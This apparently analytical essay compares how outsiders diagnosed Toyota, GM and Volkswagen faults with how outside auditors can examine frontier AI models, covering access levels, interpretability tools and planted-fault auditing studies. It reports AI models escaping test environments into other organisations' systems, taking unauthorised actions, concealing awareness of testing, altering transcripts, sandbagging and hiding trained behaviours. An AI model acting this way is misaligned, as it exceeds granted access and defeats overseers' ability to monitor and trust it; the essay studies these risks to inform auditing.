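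The last row fits poorly with the idea that expertise concentrates in the manufacturer. A Toyota witness testified that the company neither received the monitoring processor's source code from its supplier nor reviewed the software's design. Toyota's engineers therefore could not have diagnosed a fault in that processor, one of the car's main safeguards, on their own.

### Why the verdict does not refute NASA

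In October 2013 the jury found against Toyota and awarded $3 million. The two sides settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages. Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a consultancy, reported that a dozen jurors stayed behind to discuss the case and that, according to one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, they had been ready to punish the company. The consultancy later reported that Toyota had gone on to settle more than 250 other death and injury cases.

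NASA and the jury were answering different questions. NASA asked whether the electronics were a likely cause of a large group of complaints, and wanted a mechanism it could demonstrate or trace in the records. The jury had to decide whether a defect had more likely than not caused one crash. A very rare fault could cause that crash and hardly show up in the complaints or warranty data. NASA also spent four months on the software, while Barr had more than four times as long and could see code that NASA could not. If Barr is right, NASA had been misinformed about the memory too.

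But the verdict doesn't prove that Task X stopped in Bookout's car. Barr acknowledged that he couldn't identify the specific defect with complete certainty. He thought a stopped task was more likely than the alternatives, partly because inspectors had found no mechanical fault and no sign of a trapped pedal. He also said that restarting the car would have erased the evidence. Almost any large program has bugs, so finding some doesn't show that one of them caused a particular crash.

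NHTSA rejected the theory in 2015, when the owner of a 2010 Corolla cited Barr's slides in asking for an investigation. Its *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2015) pointed out that the Corolla's engine computer came from another supplier and ran different software, and that nobody had reproduced a spontaneous task failure in real driving. When engineers stopped Task X on purpose, the throttle did not suddenly open wider, and pressing or releasing the brake made the monitoring processor cut the power. Such a failure should therefore have produced complaints about dead accelerator pedals and engines losing power under braking, along with a particular trouble code. NHTSA found no sign of these in its complaints or the warranty data.

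That is a strong argument against Task X as the explanation for most complaints, but a weaker one against it as the cause of a single rare event. The two sides also still disagreed about one dangerous case. Barr's slides describe tests in which the driver was already touching the brake when the task stopped, and had to take that foot completely off the brake to end the acceleration. NHTSA maintained that the throttle would be stuck at idle then.

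NHTSA also called the theory untestable, because Barr had told the jury that there were too many possible failures to try them all. With 24 tasks that can each be running or stopped, there are 2^24 combinations, or about 16.8 million, before counting the car's speed or what the driver does next. Barr's arithmetic is right, but it means that a test that didn't produce the failure could never refute the theory. A conversation between the two sides might have reduced their disagreement. Barr says in Safety Research & Strategies' *NHTSA Denies Toyota Unintended Acceleration Defect Petition* that he tried to contact the agency's defects office but never got a reply.

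Driver error, floor mats and sticking pedals probably explain the great majority of the Toyota complaints. The software of the 2005 Camry was also less well protected than NASA believed. Outsiders established both, but they could examine Toyota's code only because a federal investigation or a lawsuit gave them access. The confidentiality agreements prevented other engineers from repeating Barr's work.

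### General Motors: a part that anyone could take apart

General Motors (GM) had information about a fault in its ignition switches but failed to understand it. The switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a bump could move the key from "run" to "accessory", which shut off the engine and power steering and disabled the airbags. GM's engineers knew about the stalling by 2005 but treated it as an inconvenience for customers, and for years they did not connect it with airbags that failed to open.

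A Wisconsin state trooper, Keith Young, made that connection in early 2007. He was reconstructing an October 2006 crash in which a Cobalt had left the road and hit trees, killing two teenage passengers. The airbags had not opened, and the car's data showed the ignition in the accessory position. Young searched for similar cases and found complaints to NHTSA and a GM bulletin warning dealers about the switch. He concluded that the key had apparently moved before the impact, preventing the airbags from opening. Researchers at Indiana University, who examined the same crash under contract to NHTSA, reported the same possible link that year.

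Young had a crash report, a public complaints database and a dealer bulletin. GM and NHTSA both had his findings in their files, along with much other information, but neither acted on them. Late in 2007 an official in NHTSA's defects office proposed investigating airbag failures in these cars, but an agency panel decided that the data did not show a clear enough trend.

It was still unclear why the problem seemed to fade in newer cars. Mark Hood, an engineer in Florida, found the reason while working for the parents of Brooke Melton, who died in her 2005 Cobalt in Georgia in 2010. Hood took her switch apart, photographed and X-rayed it, and bought a replacement from a dealer for about $30. The new switch had the same part number, but it was harder to turn, and the small spring and plunger that held the key in place were longer. Someone had corrected the design without changing the part number,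 which hid the change from anyone using GM's records to compare older and newer cars.

In April 2013, the Meltons' lawyer confronted the GM engineer responsible for the switch with this, and the engineer denied knowing of any change. Supplier documents later showed that he had approved the change in 2006. GM began its recall in February 2014 and eventually extended it to about 2.6 million cars. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor whom GM hired to investigate, found that the company's staff had not understood how their own cars worked.

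Hood could diagnose the fault without GM's software, drawings or permission because he could buy the part and measure it. But he did so only after a death, with funding from the Meltons' lawsuit.

### What the Inspector General found at NHTSA

In June 2015 the Transportation Department's Inspector General published an audit of NHTSA's defects office titled *Inadequate Data and Processes Undermine NHTSA's Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns*. Much of the agency's information came from quarterly reports in which manufacturers list deaths, injuries, complaints and warranty claims. Manufacturers had a good deal of discretion over how to classify what they reported, and NHTSA did not check whether the reports were accurate and complete.

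The office also lacked skills. Employees who interpreted statistical tests on this data told the auditors they had no training in statistics. One person first sorted the consumer complaints and set most aside within seconds. In the GM case, staff did not understand the airbag system well enough to see that the position of the key mattered, and they looked for other reasons the airbags had not deployed.

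NHTSA accepted all 17 of the audit's recommendations. More engineers would probably have helped, but a trooper had already identified the fault in a report. In 2007, the defects office lacked somebody with the time to read that report and enough knowledge of airbags to believe it.

### Volkswagen: clean in the laboratory, dirty on the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid West Virginia University to test diesel cars on American roads. European diesels polluted far more in traffic than in official tests, but the council expected the American versions to pollute less because the limits were stricter. It hoped to use them as a good example and was not looking for fraud.

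In official tests, a car runs through a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers in a laboratory. The university's engineers instead put a portable gas analyser in the back of each car, connected it to the exhaust pipe and drove on ordinary roads in California. They drove one car, a Volkswagen Passat, to Seattle and back. They measured nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs and help form smog. The US limit was 0.07 grams per mile (0.043 grams per kilometre).

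| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road, compared with the limit |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times |
| BMW X5 | At or below the limit, except on some hilly roads |

At 35 times the limit, the Jetta was emitting about 1.5 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. The result was hard to dismiss because both Volkswagens met the limit on rollers in the California Air Resources Board's laboratory, so their emissions controls evidently worked there but not on the road. The BMW's results also showed that a diesel car could stay close to the limit on the road.

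The university published the results in May 2014 without accusing anyone of cheating. Its measurements could not have proved cheating, because a defective part, a badly chosen setting or unusual driving conditions might also have produced high readings. Volkswagen offered such explanations for more than a year, and in December 2014 it began a recall that it said would fix the problem. The California board tested repaired cars and found that they still polluted too much.

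The California board and the EPA then said they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company explained the results. NHTSA does not have the power to withhold approval in this way. On September 3, 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed a defeat device, software that recognised an official test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had it.

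### Finding the defeat device in the code

The admission did not reveal exactly how the software detected a test. Contag and colleagues (2017), a team from Ruhr University Bochum and the University of California, San Diego, worked that out in *How They Did It*. They studied firmware, the software stored in a car's engine computer, using leaked technical documents that were circulating among people who modify engines.

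An official test follows a published timetable, so a car on the rollers has always covered a known distance after a given number of seconds. Volkswagen's software contained several profiles of distance against time and compared the current journey with them. It kept the emissions controls in their clean setting as long as the car stayed close to one of the profiles. When the car departed from all of them, the software treated it as being on a real road and changed the settings. Some later versions also checked whether the driver had turned the steering wheel, which is unnecessary on rollers.

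The researchers then wrote a program to search for this logic. They ran it on about 900 firmware images and found a potential defeat device in more than 400, spanning eight years. They also found a simpler method in a Fiat 500X. Its software cut back one of the emissions controls 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, while the European test lasted just under 20 minutes. Fiat Chrysler denied using illegal defeat devices.

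University researchers could therefore diagnose a manufacturer's software from outside on a large scale. But it helped that they knew from the admission that there was something to find, had documents that Volkswagen and its supplier had never meant to publish, and could infer from the test timetable what the code might check for. The search program recognised patterns they had already worked out by hand, so it could easily miss a defeat device built another way.

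### Permission to look at a car's software

American researchers who wanted to read a car's software also faced a legal risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, passed in 1998 largely to protect films and music, prohibits breaking a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. This covers car software, which is copyrighted and which manufacturers lock in their ECUs. Even a car's owner risked breaking federal law by bypassing the lock on the engine's software, although taking the engine itself apart was legal.

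Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses, on the advice of the Copyright Office. For the 2015 round, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, requested exemptions for car repair and security research. Manufacturers including GM and Deere opposed them. The EPA also opposed them, writing in July 2015 that owners would use the exemption to change engine software in ways that increased pollution.

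Two months later the agency announced Volkswagen's violations. The letter looked foolish in hindsight, but the agency's worry was justified, because some owners do pay to have their emissions controls disabled. The Clean Air Act already prohibits that, however, and a copyright rule that stops everyone from reading the code is a very broad way to enforce a pollution law. An earlier exemption also might not have exposed Volkswagen, since the researchers who eventually explained the software relied heavily on leaked documents.

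The Librarian granted both exemptions in October 2015 but delayed them for a year so that other agencies could prepare. One let owners get past the locks to diagnose, repair or lawfully modify their vehicles, but excluded the telematics and entertainment systems. The other protected good-faith security research. The Librarian has renewed both in every round since. The 2018 version of the repair exemption no longer required owners to do the work themselves, and in 2024 a new exemption covered access to the data a vehicle generates, including telematics data. In the same round, the Librarian turned down a comparable request for AI research.

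These exemptions remove a threat of prosecution, but they don't require a manufacturer to unlock its software, explain it or hand over its documentation. The law still prohibits selling tools made mainly to break such locks, and most workshops, unlike well-equipped laboratories, can't build their own. The exemptions also expire unless they are renewed, and the next round of renewals is due in 2027.

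### NHTSA's staff after the cuts of 2025

NHTSA said in 2011 that it would hire more electronics experts as its needs and budget allowed. In 2023 it set up a small office for automated driving. The agency had roughly 800 employees at the start of 2025, and in February the new administration cut about 4% of them. The Washington Post reported that three of the roughly seven people in the automated driving office lost their jobs. NHTSA replied that it had grown by about 30% under the previous administration and was still considerably larger than before.

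Elon Musk, who led the government's cost-cutting effort at the time, also ran Tesla, which NHTSA was investigating. That was a conflict of interest, but it doesn't prove that anyone chose these employees because of their work on Tesla. Many more people then accepted the government's resignation offers, and by mid-2025 Reuters was reporting that NHTSA would lose more than a quarter of its staff.

Total staff numbers are a poor measure of how many remaining employees can read a car's code or logs. Losing a few specialists from an office of seven matters more than the percentage suggests, because they may be the only people at the agency who know which records to request from a manufacturer.

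## Is the expertise needed to audit frontier AI concentrated in the companies that build it?

Many researchers outside the developers have the skills to audit a frontier model, but few have access to what they would need to examine. Developers hold their models' weights, training records and logs, and they largely decide how much computing power and time outsiders get. Even a developer cannot fully explain why its model produces a particular output, a limit with no close parallel in cars.

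### Where the researchers work

Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports a White House official's view that companies have the most expertise in AI. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, agree that most safety expertise is inside the companies, but they don't think a shortage of talent is holding back outside auditing. They point to METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test frontier models, and to SecureBio, cybersecurity companies and the big audit firms. Both claims can be true, since an audit needs enough skilled people, not most of them. Freedman and Hadfield do have an incentive to be optimistic, because they want Congress to license outside verifiers, and that plan would look weak if nobody outside the companies could do the work.

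Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is probably the most specialised skill an auditor could need. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) reviewed the field's unsolved questions. Of its first 25 authors, six were at Apollo Research and five at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, while most of the others were at universities and small research organisations. Developers clearly had no monopoly on people who know the field. However, an author list includes only those who agreed to write, so it can't replace a headcount, and it doesn't cover pay or equipment.

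People also move between frontier AI companies and outside organisations. Bilal Chughtai was at Apollo Research when that review came out in January 2025, and by December had co-written a strategy statement for Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher, now works at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. Curi reports that an Anthropic employee recently left for METR. Such moves from developers to evaluators may be the main way unpublished know-how reaches evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow.

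AI companies can also buy outside expertise. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks in 2026 about acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Goodfire among the four outside assessors that signed agreements with OpenAI in November. An acquisition would put one of the few outside teams with this skill inside a company it is supposed to assess.

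General consulting and audit firms could supply more people, but those people may not know what to test. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi's outlet that many evaluations focus on performance and leave out, for example, how often a model writes code with security flaws or how much its answers vary with the wording of a request.

### Records

Outsiders are much further behind on records. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores developers on what they disclose, in its Foundation Model Transparency Index. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* covers o3 and o4-mini, two models that OpenAI released in April 2025. The first 29 indicators concern data and computing power, and OpenAI scored on one of them, for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can block it. An auditor tracing a behaviour back to its cause would have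 found little to work with:

| What an auditor would want to know | What OpenAI had disclosed |
|---|---|
| Where the training data came from | General categories, such as public web pages and material from partners |
| Whether other AI models wrote some of the data, and for what purpose | Nothing |
| How the company processed the data | "Rigorous filtering", with a few examples of what it tried to remove |
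| How much data and computing power the training used | Nothing |
| Whether any financially independent party had direct access to the data | Nothing |

The score is an imperfect measure of evaluators' access to diagnostic information, because several of the 29 indicators, such as water use, have no bearing on diagnosis, and a developer may privately show an evaluator unpublished information. Practice may also have changed since these models came out. Still, the goblin investigation depended on comparing scored answers from training, and an outsider who doesn't know what data a model learned from can hardly begin such a comparison.

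In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic describes details of training and computing power as commercially sensitive. It proposes to show private information to selected evaluators and let them publish their conclusions, and it has started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company does, which implies that evaluators currently understand less.

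Such access was still unusual at the start of 2026. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments relied on public information and publicly available products. They describe four levels of assurance for audits and place the best current practice at the lowest. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They judge that the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so even a developer that gave auditors full access could not yet get the most reliable kind of audit.

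Anthropic has released a dataset, listed on its *Societal Impacts* page, to help independent researchers study how people use Claude. It should help them learn how the model affects its users. It is less useful for finding out why the model behaves as it does, because that depends on the training records.

Developers can also cite evaluators' security as a reason to limit access. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier that year. In March, attackers stole a key for running public models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake. The attempt failed, and METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. A developer could reasonably hesitate to send its weights to an organisation of METR's size, but this worry hardly applies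 if the evaluator examines them on the developer's premises.

### Computing power and time

Running a model costs money, and evaluators of closed models mostly run them on the developer's computers. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in summer 2026 that researchers often get one connection with a usage cap and have to share it with other testers. They reach the cap quickly and can't complete large tests before the release. Some testers also said they now had days to study a model instead of weeks.

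METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it accepts access and tokens, the small pieces of text by which developers measure and charge for use, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. This avoids the problem of a company paying its own examiner, but the company still partly controls the size of the examination. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side". Chan attributed the short testing periods and limited access to this dependence.

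Good tests are also becoming expensive. A client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which a model would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, said the company would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against governments such as Russia's and North Korea's. Ten flaws would cost $500,000 to $1 million before anyone ran a model. That is about as much as Brundage and colleagues expect an entire limited audit to cost, or more. One developer dismissed this concern and told Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. That would be risky, because OpenAI's models had just broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

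The timing of an examination matters as well as its length. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It recommends embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the developer, and has an interest in this remedy because it is trying to become one. But its point about timing doesn't depend on that interest, since evaluators can't find faults in a model they haven't yet seen.

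Short deadlines limit diagnosis more than detection. A few days may be enough to notice that a model sometimes deceives its users. Finding out why takes longer, even for people with full access. NASA and Michael Barr's team each spent months on Toyota's throttle software and still disagreed about what it could do.

### Published tools and closed weights

Developers publish many of their methods for looking inside models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most useful, the natural language autoencoder, which was built at Anthropic. It produces text explanations of a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent what the model is processing. The tool consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first turns an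 activation into a short text, and the second is trained to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for close reconstructions, so the text has to carry information about the activation.

This training does not directly reward text for being readable or true, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods. They used the tool in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. An outsider reading only the model's answers would have seen no direct sign of this.

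Anthropic's researchers released the training code, along with finished versions of the tool for popular open models. Nobody outside Anthropic can build one for Claude, because that requires starting with two copies of the model and having enough computing power to train both. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of another tool, a "lens" that picks out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. Their code and a demonstration on an open model are also public. An outside researcher who wants to examine Claude with these tools is in much the same position as a workshop that has a good scan tool but no diagnostic port to plug it into.

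### What outsiders can do without permission

Evaluators do not need a developer's goodwill to study open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights. METR's list of evaluation reports contains 15 entries, 12 of them partnerships with developers. The other three, which METR produced without any company's involvement, covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese model families with open weights.

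In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used access to model weights to compare individual neurons, the small units of calculation that make up much of a model, before and after further training. The comparison helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in a model. They also found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested, which are supposed to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, appeared to hide it instead. They did this work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, but a university group with enough computing power could have done it too.

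Open weights are only a partial substitute. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones, so a danger that appears first in the strongest models will not show up in open ones right away. The downloaded weights also don't include the training records or the logs of what the model did for its users. And a fault can be specific to one company's training, as with ChatGPT's goblins, whose cause nobody could have found by studying Qwen.

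Outsiders can sometimes notice a fault in a closed model before its developer does, if the model acts on the outsiders' computers. In the July 2026 breach, Hugging Face's security team noticed suspicious activity, though OpenAI says it did too. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges. In both cases the outsiders had their own logs.

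Without such logs, outsiders have to wait for the company to find and report problems. Anthropic's models broke into three other organisations' systems during tests, and Freedman and Hadfield note that nobody detected this at the time. Anthropic found it months later, when it went back through its records after OpenAI's announcement. The misconfigured test environment belonged to an outside contractor, so being independent of the developer did not guarantee noticing the break-ins.

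### Cheaper labour for both sides

AI agents may reduce the need for scarce human auditors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had agents investigate a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Agents given a new tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without the model's training data. A small evaluator can rent the same commercial agents as anyone else and run many at once.

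Developers have the same agents and more computers to run them on. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system to find jailbreaks, or ways past a model's safeguards, in the filters that guard against chemical and biological weapons. The system had to match or exceed everything found by the hundreds of outsiders in the company's bug bounty, which pays people for reporting weaknesses. Anthropic says in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it completed the goal on October 6, nearly three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September.

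Anthropic made that comparison itself, and finding jailbreaks is a narrower job than explaining them. If the result is right, though, one company can now do alone what used to take many outsiders. That is good for safety in the short run, but it could weaken the company's reason for paying the outsiders, who would then lose income and practice. Automation makes auditing cheaper for everyone, but the advantage is greatest for whoever has the most computing power and the fewest restrictions on what to examine.

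### A product without a design

When a car's software fails, there is a design to consult. NASA could read Toyota's drawings and code because engineers had produced them. Toyota had never received the code for the monitoring processor, but the supplier knew what the processor was meant to do. Volkswagen's defeat device puzzled regulators for over a year, although the people who wrote it could have explained it quickly.

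A developer chooses the data and writes the program that trains a model, but training sets the weights, and nobody decides what any particular weight is for. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a 2025 essay that nobody can say precisely why a model picks one word over another when summarising a text. He compared building a model to growing a plant, where people set the conditions but can't predict the exact structure that results. The introduction to Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where its interpretability team publishes, also says that nobody really knows how these models work internally.

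A developer's advantage therefore comes mostly from knowing what it did to the model. OpenAI found the reward that had encouraged the word "goblin" and could remove it without explaining how the weights produced the word. This knowledge is a form of diagnostic expertise and is often enough to fix a problem. It is less useful when a behaviour has no obvious origin in the records, or when an auditor wants to know what a model would do in an untested situation.

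Two leading teams that tried to work out how AI models work internally have lowered their ambitions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., December 2025) describes Google DeepMind's turn from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems it could solve directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic. The Anthropic team had long aimed to break a model down into understandable parts and describe how they work together, but a complete account has proved difficult. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Tools that translate internal activity into text have made more progress and already support monitors that Anthropic runs on its products, but Lindsey says they aren't reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

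Goodfire is more optimistic. Many researchers had given up on interpreting individual neurons because a single neuron often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an early image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that much of this confusion came from flaws in the early model's architecture and from weak tools. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata says researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of weights. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) supports this with evidence that neurons in language models are predictable and that short descriptions can capture what they do.

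Shone and Dunlap's results fit this view, which is somewhat reassuring because they don't work for Goodfire. But Cammarata calls the idea a working hypothesis. Even labeling every neuron would not explain a decision that thousands of them produced together.

The disagreement affects how much outside auditors would gain from access to a model's weights. If Goodfire is right, a skilled outsider with the weights could soon understand a model about as well as its developer does, and the developers' refusal to share weights would be the main obstacle. If complete explanations remain unattainable, the weights alone will help less, and auditors will depend more on training records, which are even harder to get.

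Outside auditors with only black-box access will probably find it harder to tell why a model gives the answers it does. Much of what they know about this comes from the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, auditors will increasingly need to read activations, which requires white-box access.

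The Hugging Face breach showed that a developer can lose access to a model too. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that METR could not run the main model involved when it investigated, and that OpenAI told METR its own researchers couldn't either. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page one and found no mention of activations or interpretability. A word search can't prove that nobody examined the model's internals, but the published explanation rests mainly on what the agents had written, and some of them had tried to alter their transcripts. Neither METR nor OpenAI's researchers could test that explanation by rerunning the model.

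## How much does inside access improve an AI audit?

Inside access helps most with questions that a model's answers can't settle, such as whether the model is lying. It adds little for questions about the answers themselves, such as whether a model treats two groups of people equally. In experiments with planted faults, auditors who could look inside a model still missed many of the faults.

### What an auditor can ask at each level

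*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds a level between black-box and white-box access called grey-box access, which gives evaluators a limited view of a model's internals. It treats information about the model, such as what data it was trained on, separately. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, goes further and describes evaluators who have an employee's access to staff and documents.

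| What the auditor gets | A question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Outputs | Does the model give dangerous help when asked? |
| Outputs of a version trained without refusals | Is the model unable to do a dangerous task, or only refusing? |
| Word probabilities | How likely is an answer that has not yet appeared in testing? |
| Internal activations | Is the model processing something that it does not write down? |
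| Weights, and the means to retrain them | Can further training bring out a hidden ability? |
| Training data | Where could the model have learned a behaviour? |
| Internal documents, test results and staff | Do the developer's tests and monitoring work as it claims? |

A language model calculates how likely each possible next word is before it picks one. An auditor who can see these probabilities can use them to calculate how likely a specific dangerous answer is, without waiting for it to appear. If the model gives that answer once in 10,000 tries, an auditor who sees only outputs would need about 10,000 tries to see it once.

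Outputs are also becoming weaker evidence, because models can sometimes distinguish tests from real use. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model with this ability could behave well during a test and differently afterwards, so it argues that evaluators need white-box access. Apollo wants this access for itself, but Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 showed that the worry is well founded.

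Even with complete access to a model's weights, an auditor can't learn from them how the company operates. Apollo Research gives the example of whether a developer monitors every copy of a model that its own staff are running. To find out, an auditor has to read internal documents and talk to the people responsible.

### Games with a planted fault

Researchers can measure how much access helps by planting a fault in a model and asking auditors to find it. Marks and colleagues did this with a hidden objective in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, while the team limited to black-box access did not.

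That supports giving auditors deep access, but a single model and a handful of teams can't show how large the advantage is, because differences in skill or luck could produce the same result. The successful team also had both the model's weights and its training data, while the other had neither, so the result doesn't show how much each helped. A developer deciding what to share would want to know, because weights and training data expose different secrets. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a similar game with models that hid their abilities, and found that deeper access did not make their auditing team reliable.

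In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison, using 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. They gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and then trained it not to confess. The auditor, an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, chatted with the model, used one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The researchers counted an audit as a success if any guess was right, and repeated the audit 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

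The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with chat alone. Its best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the model's internals. With this tool, a second AI model wrote many varied openings, and the audited model continued them as plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant. White-box tools, which use those internals, helped less. On the easiest models to audit, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. One tool, which altered activations to make the model more honest, lowered the overall rate to 22.3%.

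These results don't contradict the result of the earlier game, because none of the tools gave the agent the training data. Haiku 4.5 is also a small model from 2025, and a stronger agent or a human specialist might have made better use of the activations. The agent's skill limited these audits as much as its access did. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools which produced good clues in separate tests often failed to help the agent, because it used them too little or couldn't tell the clues from noise.

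### Can more queries replace deeper access?

Developers resist giving access, so it would be useful to know whether more queries or more computing power could make up for limited access. Goyal and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, varied all three and ran every combination 64 times. Their auditor was a probe, a small neural network trained on labelled examples to do one auditing task. They measured its computing power by the number of weights it had.

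| | Fairness gap | Manipulated responses | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion weights |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Weights in the probe | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Measure of success | Average error of the estimate | AUROC | AUROC |

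A classifier sorts cases into categories, such as "approve" and "reject". AUROC measures how well a probe separates two kinds of response, such as lies and honest replies. It is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply. A probe that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

The fairness gap is the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups:

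gap = |average for group A − average for group B|

A classifier that approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other has a gap of 0.15. More queries reduced the error in the probe's estimate of the gap by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was not too small. A larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small benefit from deeper access is expected, because the gap is an average of outputs and an auditor with enough outputs can already estimate it.

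In the second task, the auditor asks for the classifier's response to one input, and a dishonest developer sends its response to another. Volkswagen's defeat device did something similar in emissions tests. Goyal and colleagues chose substitute inputs for which the classifier gave the opposite answer with similar confidence, so that nothing looked odd.

With only the final answer, the probe scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or how many queries it made. Access to the classifier's raw score, the number behind its answer, added 0.08 on average. A neural network passes an input through a series of layers, and the hidden layers between input and output hold intermediate results. Access to the hidden layer closest to the output added another 0.06, the middle one almost nothing, and the one closest to the input 0.05. This brought the average to about 0.69, which is better than guessing but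 far from reliable, though some combinations did better. When the probe had more than the final answer, extra queries helped up to about 100 per classifier.

The dishonest developer in this task sent real activations from the wrong input. Inventing a consistent set of false activations would be harder, but Goyal and colleagues think an auditor would need a more sophisticated probe and many samples to detect them.

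The third task used existing transcripts in which a language model labels a simple statement true or false. In some of them, the model had hidden instructions to deceive the user. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not those instructions. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 added about 0.17 without access to hidden layers, but only about 0.06 with access. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

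### A level curve, worked through

A level curve joins all the combinations of resources that produce equally good audits, much as a contour line on a map joins points of equal height. If it passes through a point with many queries and shallow access and another with few queries and deep access, the auditor can exchange one for the other. These are the average AUROC scores of the largest probe on the lie task:

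| Model audited | 3,000 transcripts, word probabilities only | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 180 transcripts, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.884 |
| Gemma | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.952 |
| Llama | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.952 |
| Qwen | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.987 |

On Mistral, 3,000 transcripts with word probabilities gave nearly the same result as 180 transcripts with one hidden layer, at 0.88. A developer that refused to share the layer could therefore make up for this by giving the auditor about 17 times as many transcripts. On Gemma, it would take about 30 times as many. On Llama and Qwen, 3,000 transcripts without a hidden layer gave worse results than 100 with one, so no number of transcripts tested could replace access to the layer.

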